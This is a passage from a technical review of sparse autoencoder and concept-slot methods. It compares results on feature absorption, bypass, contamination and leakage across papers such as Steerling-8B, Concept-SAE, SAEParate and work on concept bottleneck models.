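In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) change the training data and keep the loss the same. During training, they replace 30% of the tokens in each text with an ellipsis before the language model processes it. This changes the context of the remaining tokens and therefore their activations, which should break up some of the co-occurrences that encourage absorption. They used Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features. The table gives absorption, converted so that lower is better.

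| Active features per token | Pythia-160M, no masking | Pythia-160M, masking | Gemma 2 2B, no masking | Gemma 2 2B, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.115 | 0.092 | 0.054 |
| 40 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 80 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| 160 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Masking lowered absorption at every setting on Pythia but only at the two smaller budgets on Gemma. Most differences are below 0.03, about as much as scores seem to vary between training runs, judging by those of Ghosh and colleagues. In these comparisons, masking reduced explained variance by at most about one percentage point. Masking half of the tokens lowered absorption further on Pythia but reduced explained variance by 2.6 points.

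It is unclear why masking would help with spelling. "Short" and "starts with S" are properties of the same token, so replacing other tokens never separates them. If the effect is real, it may come from changes in how activations vary with context.

Adaptive temporal masking, which Li and Ren (2025) propose in *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, switches off features instead of tokens. It multiplies running averages of each feature's activation and its influence on the reconstruction error to get an importance score, then randomly masks features with low scores. The loss still contains an L1 penalty, so absorption still lowers the loss.

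Li and Ren trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and report an absorption score of 0.007, compared with 0.140 for TopK. However, their SAE had an average of 3,280 active features per token, while the TopK SAE had 40. Absorption falls as more features become active, and 3,280 is more than the 2,304 dimensions of the activations. The closest comparison is a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a firing threshold for each feature and scored 0.011 with 2,666 active features. Li and Ren also trained on only 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what the other researchers used. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that their method reduces absorption at a useful level of sparsity.

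### Distilling a core of useful features

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find features that remain useful from one training run to the next. They start from a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and repeat a cycle:

1. For each feature in the smallest dictionary, estimate how strongly it affects the language model's next-token loss, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that loss along its decoder direction.
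2. Keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total. This set is the core.
3. Train a new SAE that includes the core in every nested dictionary. Copy and freeze the core's encoder rows, and start all other weights afresh.

After seven cycles, 197 features had appeared in both of the last two cores. The researchers then trained new SAEs around these 197.

This could reduce absorption for two reasons. First, a parent's feature can develop a gap for a child only if its encoder row acquires a negative component along the child's direction. A frozen row cannot acquire one, although it may already have one from an earlier cycle. Second, in the main version, core features don't count towards the budget of active features, so switching one off doesn't make room for another.

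In the benchmark plots, SAEs with the core show less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs. The core adds active features, which would by itself lower the absorption score, so Martin-Linares and Ling also trained a version in which the core counts towards the budget of active features. They found similar trends. At the smallest budgets, a language model's descriptions of the features became much less accurate. Finding the core takes seven training runs, but reusing it takes no more compute than training one Matryoshka SAE.

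### Gains beyond spelling

Nearly all of these absorption scores are for first-letter features, and even those scores vary widely between papers for the same design. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a mean full-absorption score of 0.25 for a Matryoshka SAE, five times the rate that Bussmann and colleagues report. The paper's own design, which adds a loss based on token order, scored 0.28, a small difference given the spread of about 0.16 around each mean. Outside artificial data, the clearest evidence that a Matryoshka SAE can keep a general feature whole is a single example, the feature for female words in children's stories.

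Results are mixed on benchmarks that are closer to practical use. Bussmann and colleagues used 35 classification tasks, such as detecting a profession, a sentiment or a programming language, and found that the best single feature of a Matryoshka SAE did better than that of a BatchTopK SAE at every sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues found that these two designs and OrtSAE performed about equally on such tasks, although their absorption rates differed widely. The three also performed about equally on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one attribute of a city, for example, without changing the others. Martin-Linares and Ling, however, found that their distilled core improved results on RAVEL. On a model trained to play chess, where the true state of the board is known, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs, and slightly worse with 150 or more active features.

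Lower absorption may not cause the observed gains. In the experiments with balanced weights, a fraction of 0.75 gave the best results on classification and on removing one class, although a fraction of 1 discourages absorption more strongly. Hedging probably accounts for part of the difference.

Masking tokens improved classification on changed data, such as translated text. With 20 active features, the mean AUC on eight datasets rose by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma. Linear probes on the raw activations still did better in both models, so the gain is not yet a reason to prefer an SAE when labels are available.

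### Nuisance factors that are correlated but not nested

These designs mainly target hierarchies, and most nuisance factors do not form a hierarchy with the concept. Half of the film reviews are favourable, and half of the favourable reviews and a tenth of the others are in French. The toy experiments on hedging showed that a sufficiently large ordinary SAE can correctly learn two correlated factors, like language and sentiment here.

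A Matryoshka SAE could do worse. Suppose the "favourable" feature belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "French" feature only to the largest. The best "favourable" feature for the smallest dictionary also writes 0.4 of the French direction, by the formula for hedging. The best one for the largest dictionary writes none of it, because no other feature can remove the excess from favourable English reviews. If the two directions are perpendicular and the "favourable" feature fires at 1 on exactly the favourable reviews, minimising the combined reconstruction error gives the following mixtures.

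| Weight of the smallest dictionary, relative to the largest | French component in the "favourable" feature |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka SAE) | 0.28 |

A design that removes absorption can therefore introduce contamination that an ordinary SAE would not have, and the absorption score would not measure it. The risk is greater for rarer nuisance factors, since a factor as common as French would probably get its own feature even in a dictionary of 2,048.

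A penalty on similar directions should help here if both factors have features. The mixture in the last row has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the French direction, while the correct feature's is 0. But if the language model itself represents the two factors with overlapping directions, the penalty would distort a correct pair of features. Masking random tokens changes the context, but French reviews remain as favourable as before. Selecting features by their effect on the next token would not exclude French either, because a text's language strongly affects the next word.

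The most relevant measurements are the scores for spurious correlation removal, because gender and profession are correlated without being nested. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.08 and 0.09 higher than BatchTopK on the two models, and OrtSAE scored 0.01 and 0.05 higher. But in Chanin's audit, some flawed dictionaries scored higher than a perfect one on this measure, so a higher score does not establish that the features are cleaner. None of these language-model experiments varied how often a concept and a nuisance factor occurred together and then checked whether their features stayed separate.

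## Training methods that keep slots and free features apart

Labels determine when a concept slot should fire but don't restrict what the free features represent. Some training methods add such a restriction, and they differ mainly in what the free features can still represent.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It learns by filling in masked tokens, and its slots and free features are part of the model itself. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the Guide Labs researchers describe a concept module between the model's last layer and its output layer. For each token, the module splits the last layer's activation *h* into three parts:

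$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ are weighted sums of concept directions. The sum $\hat k$ covers 33,732 labelled concepts, which act as slots, and $\hat u$ covers 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which act as free features. The term ε is the residual.

An automatic annotator supplied the labels, which include subject matter, tone and demographic groups. Each label applies to a whole passage rather than to a token. If a slot's activation on token *t* is $k_t$, the model's estimate that the concept occurs in the passage is $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$, and training compares this estimate with the label. One token with an activation near 1 is enough to match a positive label, so the slot can stay off on other tokens that express the concept, which makes bypass possible.

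Several parts of the training procedure are meant to keep the labelled and unlabelled parts separate. The unlabelled part learns to match the target

$$h - \hat k_{\text{true}},$$

where $\hat k_{\text{true}}$ is what the slots would contribute if their activations equalled the true labels. Suppose a concept should contribute 1 unit along its direction, but its slot fires at only 0.3. Subtracting the slot's actual contribution would leave 0.7 units for the free features to learn, so they would take over the concept exactly where the slot fails. Subtracting the contribution based on the label leaves nothing. The target is only approximate for individual tokens, because the labels cover whole passages.

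The independence loss is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between the dimensions of $\hat k$ and those of $\hat u$. Its gradient updates only the unlabelled part. The loss can therefore remove a copy of a concept from the free features (bypass), but it cannot remove a nuisance factor from a slot (contamination).

During training, the Guide Labs researchers also randomly replace $\hat k$ with $\hat k_{\text{true}}$, with a probability that starts at 1 and is 0.5 from the middle of pretraining onwards. True labels contain only the concept, so when they are used, the language-modelling loss cannot train the slots to carry other information. The researchers similarly replace $\hat u$, the unlabelled part, with its target. They also randomly drop the residual at a rate of 10% to reduce the model's reliance on it.

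Feeding in labels and dropping the residual also make the language-modelling loss depend on how the module divides *h*. Without these measures, the three parts would always add up to *h*, so the division would not affect the model's output.

### What the ablations measured

The Guide Labs researchers tested these choices on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time.

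| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Five times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones, instead of three | No measurable difference |
| Unlabelled directions limited to 256 dimensions | Concept contribution of about 0.80 instead of 0.90 |
| No residual | Accuracy of about 0.31 instead of 0.36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sentence endings, and a higher language-modelling loss |
| True labels phased out completely, instead of to 50% | Concept alignment of about 2.6 instead of 3.7 |
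| Target for the unlabelled part phased out completely, instead of to 50% | Small differences |

Concept contribution is the share of the output scores' magnitude that comes from $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ together rather than from the residual. Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens promoted by a slot's direction match the concept's name.

Neither concept contribution nor concept alignment detects bypass, where a concept moves from its slot into the unlabelled features. Concept contribution can stay the same because it counts both the slots and the unlabelled features, and concept alignment depends only on the slots' directions. The ablations did not track the independence loss, so they do not show that additional unlabelled capacity is harmless.

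How much performance drops when the residual is removed may depend on other settings. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) found in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that models with and without an earlier version of the module, which had no residual, performed almost equally well. They also tested the separation by measuring a probing gap, which is the AUC of a probe on the concept representation minus that of a probe on the rest of the representation. The gap was positive at every model size. But the rest of the representation could still reveal the concept, since a gap of 0.05, for example, could come from AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90.

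### The late rise in dependence

In the full pretraining run, the independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of training and then rose sharply, peaking at around 2.7. The Guide Labs researchers attribute the rise to two schedules, which by then masked most of the input tokens and made the model rely more on its own predicted concepts than on true labels. The smaller runs had not shown this rise. The explanation fits the timing, but the researchers did not repeat the run with only one schedule changed.

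They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with several changes:

- They returned to masking levels spread evenly between low and high, and phased out the true labels completely, since no labels are available when people use the model.
- They divided the independence loss into two equal terms. One penalises covariance between the slots and the unlabelled part, and the other does the same for the slots and the residual.
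- They raised the rate of dropping the residual from 10% to 30%.
- They kept only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and 128 strongest unlabelled ones on each token.
- In four short phases, they added a concept's direction to the model's activations and trained the model to activate the matching slot and produce words typical of the concept.

The independence loss fell 19%, from 1.91 to 1.55, while concept contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876 and concept alignment rose from 3.73 to 3.77. The new penalty may not explain the fall in the independence loss, because that loss depends on the size of the two parts as well as their correlation, so smaller contributions would also reduce it. In the smaller models, a final training phase that included keeping only the strongest concepts lowered the independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10.

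Steering also improved, with the average score for expressing the intended concept rising from 1.07 to 1.25 and the score for text quality from 0.97 to 1.06, both on scales from 0 to 2. These scores do not measure whether steering one concept also changed others, so they do not test for contamination.

All these measurements come from Guide Labs, which also designed the model. They are weak evidence about SAEs because Steerling-8B's language model and dictionary are trained together, so training can change the activations to fit the slots. An SAE is trained on activations that are already fixed, so a separation penalty changes only the description of the network, and may make that description less accurate. Joint training has a different risk, because the penalty can push the network itself to satisfy it in ways that nobody intended.

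### Training the slots first

Concept-SAE works on frozen image models and trains its parts in order. Ding and colleagues first train the slots' encoder to predict whether each concept is present and where it is in the image. They freeze it and train a decoder to reconstruct the activation from the slots alone. Then they freeze that decoder too and train 36 free features to minimise

$$\big\|\hat h_{\text{free}} + \hat h_{\text{concept}} - h\big\|_2^2$$

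plus an L1 penalty. The free features gain nothing by copying what the slots already reconstruct, which should reduce bypass.

Bypass can still occur, because the free features learn what remains after subtracting the slots' actual output, not the output that the true labels would give. Whenever a slot misses its concept, the concept stays in the remainder, and the free features can learn it. In the earlier example, training would favor free features that supply the missing 0.7 units.

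Training the slots' decoder without the free features also encourages contamination. In the film reviews, when no feature for French exists yet, the best direction for a "favourable" slot includes 0.4 of the French direction, as in hedging. Freezing the decoder then keeps the French component in the slot, even if a free feature for French appears later.

Ding and colleagues found some evidence that their slots carry relatively little information about the background. When they trained slots for facial attributes, the reconstruction error in the background was 1.40 to 1.47 times that in the face at three layers of an image classifier. The ratio was 0.98 to 1.02 for a method that represents each concept by learned vectors without supervising its location. The slots probably carried less about the background because their training labels included each concept's location.

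Location does not help with nuisance factors in the face itself. When the classifier mistook men for women, raising the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" could correct its answer. The classifier may use beards to recognise men, or the "beard" slot may also write other male features, since nearly everyone with a beard is a man. Ding and colleagues state that their training order prevents leakage into the free features, but they do not probe those features for the labelled concepts.

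In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler design, the guided sparse autoencoder (G-SAE), which ties features to labelled concepts, such as toxicity, during training. They report better detection and steering than with ordinary SAEs. However, labels on activations alone do not rule out bypass or contaminated decoder directions.

### Slots for nuisance factors

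One way to stop free features from bypassing a slot is to leave them out. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) do this in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, using only labelled concepts. They work with the numerical representations of prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. Each attribute, such as blond hair or holding a gun, has a block of ten numbers. The block is zero when the prompt lacks the attribute, and otherwise has the same learned values in every prompt.

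Because these values do not vary, each attribute *k* always adds one fixed vector $v_k$ to the reconstruction. For a prompt with the set of attributes *S*, the output is

$$\hat x = \sum_{k \in S} v_k.$$

This is a linear regression on the labels, so blocks of ten numbers can express no more than blocks of one. However, El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks could separate concepts more finely.

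Unlike comparing averages, regression can separate correlated factors if both have labels. In the film reviews, adding a label for French completely removes the French component from the "favourable" direction. A slot for a nuisance factor is therefore useful even if nobody intends to read or edit it. The labels need to be accurate, though. If they miss half of the French reviews at random, the "favourable" direction still contains about 0.26 of the French direction.

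Steerling-8B has many slots of this kind, including ones for tone and demographic groups, which are often nuisance factors for other concepts. The Guide Labs researchers did not test whether these slots make the other slots purer.

Even perfect labels may not determine every direction. Suppose each prompt specifies exactly one hair colour and one eye colour. Adding any vector to all the hair-colour directions and subtracting it from all the eye-colour directions would leave every reconstruction unchanged. The data would then determine the effect of replacing brown hair with blond hair, but not the effect of removing hair colour.

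El Harzli and colleagues trained on about 1,500 prompts and inspected more than 50 images after swapping hair colours. The swap worked every time, including for combinations absent from training, but some edits also changed other parts of the image. Contamination could cause this, because an unlabelled factor has no slot or free feature of its own. The trained version has no encoder, so it cannot detect attributes in a new prompt.

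### SAEParate: separating patterns of features

SAEParate uses labels but reserves no slots. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a way to stop an image generator from producing a chosen concept. In the paper's hardest test, the generator must stop producing a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while remaining able to produce dogs in other styles and other cartoon images.

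For each training image, they average the SAE's activations over positions, giving more weight to those most relevant to the concept, and obtain a vector $r_i$. If images *i* and *j* show the same concept, their contrastive loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(r_i, r_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\cos(r_i, r_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where τ sets how strongly the loss focuses on the most similar images. The loss falls when images of the same concept activate similar features and images of different concepts activate different ones. SAEParate also adds a layer to the encoder so that it can separate the concepts more easily.

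The table compares three SAE methods on removing combinations of a style and an object. SAeUron uses an ordinary SAE, while SAEmnesia assigns each labelled concept to one feature. The consistency scores measure how well the generator preserves images that share only the style or only the object with the target. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Method | Target removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated images preserved |
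|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

SAEmnesia was not designed for combinations, so its results on single objects are a fairer test. It removed the target in 94.7% of cases, compared with 78.8% for SAeUron. But it preserved other objects in 91.4% of cases and styles in 88.5%, compared with 95.5% and 95.6% for SAeUron. Contaminated slots would produce this pattern, but so could stronger suppression. SAEParate removed the target in 95.2% of cases and preserved other objects and styles about as well as SAeUron.

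In a smaller test, the contrastive loss alone raised the object removal rate from 58% to 84%. The additional encoder layer alone lowered it to 48%, but the two together raised it to 96%. Together they also reduced the similarity between the average patterns of different concepts from 0.73 to 0.06, while neither change alone brought it below 0.64.

This separation may make general features less likely to form. Since the activations cannot be negative, two patterns have a cosine similarity of zero only if they share no active features. When Kim and colleagues train on combinations, they treat dogs in two different styles as different concepts and push them apart especially strongly. The loss therefore discourages a general "dog" feature and favours a separate set of features for each combination. This is useful for deleting one combination, but not for detecting dogs across styles. Kim and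 colleagues acknowledge that SAEParate still suffers from feature splitting and absorption, and suggest that combining it with Matryoshka SAEs might help.

### Objections to separation penalties

Decorrelation can remove real relations. If every company in a dataset has a single office, someone's employer determines the city they work in. A correct free feature for the city will then be correlated with the "employer" slot, and a decorrelation penalty will push that feature away from the correct solution. Yang and colleagues' AlignSAE penalizes correlation between slots and free features, so it carries the same risk.

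A penalty meant to prevent bypass can also cause contamination. In the film reviews, the free feature for French becomes uncorrelated with the verdict if the "favourable" slot writes 0.4 of the French direction in its place. A small penalty weight limits this effect. Measuring the covariance separately within French and English reviews would prevent it, because the French feature is constant within each language, but this requires language labels.

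Information can also remain in a nonlinear form, which a covariance penalty does not detect. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, cite a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues in which training the concepts and the final task together caused substantial leakage even when the concepts were decorrelated. A mutual information penalty can detect nonlinear dependence. In the bird experiment by Zabounidis and colleagues, this penalty made the model rely more on its concepts than whitening did. Adversarial removal instead trains a classifier to find the concept in the free features and trains the free features to make that classifier fail, but a different classifier may still find the concept.

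The Guide Labs researchers reply that linear independence is enough for attributing Steerling-8B's output scores, but that does not help someone who wants to delete a concept completely.

Training on an interpretability measure also makes the measure less trustworthy. Two of Steerling-8B's four interpretability measures, the independence loss and the loss for predicting concept labels, are also training objectives. Dropout on the residual directly encourages a higher score on a third, concept contribution. The fourth, concept alignment, was a more independent test during pretraining, because no loss linked a concept's direction to particular words. But the later steering phases rewarded the model for producing words typical of each concept, so the final alignment score is no longer independent either. The Guide Labs researchers could also report measures that training did not optimise, such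 as nonlinear probes on the unlabelled part or the effect of swapping that part between inputs.

### Side channels and the case for leakage

Researchers who build concept bottleneck models disagree about whether an unlabelled side channel remedies leakage or is a form of it. Sinha and Zhang describe work that attributes leakage to bottlenecks with too few concepts. The model encodes other information it needs for its task in the concepts it has. Unlabelled concepts or a side channel can hold this information instead. For the same reason, free features can reduce contamination of slots, but they also let the model bypass the slots.

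Researchers also disagree about whether binary or continuous concept values leak more. Sinha and Zhang cite the study by Mahinpei and colleagues as evidence that values of exactly 0 or 1 cause more leakage than continuous ones. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the same study as evidence that continuous values cause leakage. His reading is more plausible, since a value of 0 or 1 can hold at most one bit and a continuous value can hold much more. SAE slots usually have continuous activations.

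In a paper from June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful and often unavoidable, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts cannot reliably recognise reptiles. An accurate model must get the missing information from somewhere else. He calls leakage benign if the unlabelled information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in the part that a user edits.

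To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures the model's accuracy when every concept is set to its true value. This resembles feeding true labels into Steerling-8B, because in both cases the unlabelled part doesn't have to supply the labelled concepts. He tested it on bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts.

| | Bottleneck with little leakage | Side channel of 500 units and the new loss |
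|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bird species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean AUC for detecting concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

He also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. The model with the side channel and the new loss shared an average of 4.3 of them with the bottleneck, close to the 4.5 shared by two bottlenecks with different random seeds. A model with a side channel but without the new loss shared only 2.0. With the new loss, the side channel therefore did not displace the concepts from the most important positions. In another experiment, he replaced some neurons of an ordinary network with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond correctly to these values, and the neurons came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although no loss trained them to do so.

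The traditional objections to leakage are that it makes edits unpredictable, prevents users from reconstructing how the model reached its answer, and may lead the model to rely on shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga answers the first objection only for models trained with a suitable loss. Some of the leaky models he tested without that loss hardly improved when given true concepts. Even for models trained with the loss, success with true concepts is limited evidence that edits are predictable, because the loss trains for exactly that situation. Zabounidis and colleagues found that models that performed equally well with true concepts differed greatly when given wrong ones.

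He replies to the second objection that no model can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is persuasive if users can see how much of an answer the concepts explain. Steerling-8B allows this for each output score, but a side channel in a nonlinear model may not.

He accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a general problem of neural networks, and he does not try to rebut the objection. For nuisance factors, this is the most important objection. If certain birds usually appear in front of water in the training data, the background helps predict the species, so his first condition requires the unlabelled part to include the background.

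The free features in an SAE exist to represent whatever the slots do not, so it is fine for them to represent the background. His second condition is the one that matters, and he compares it to the goal of giving each SAE feature a single meaning. The condition rules out a complete copy of a concept in the free features, because the slot would then add no information, but it still allows contamination. For example, a "favourable" slot that also writes some of the French direction can meet the condition as long as the free features represent French too, yet editing that slot would still change the language.
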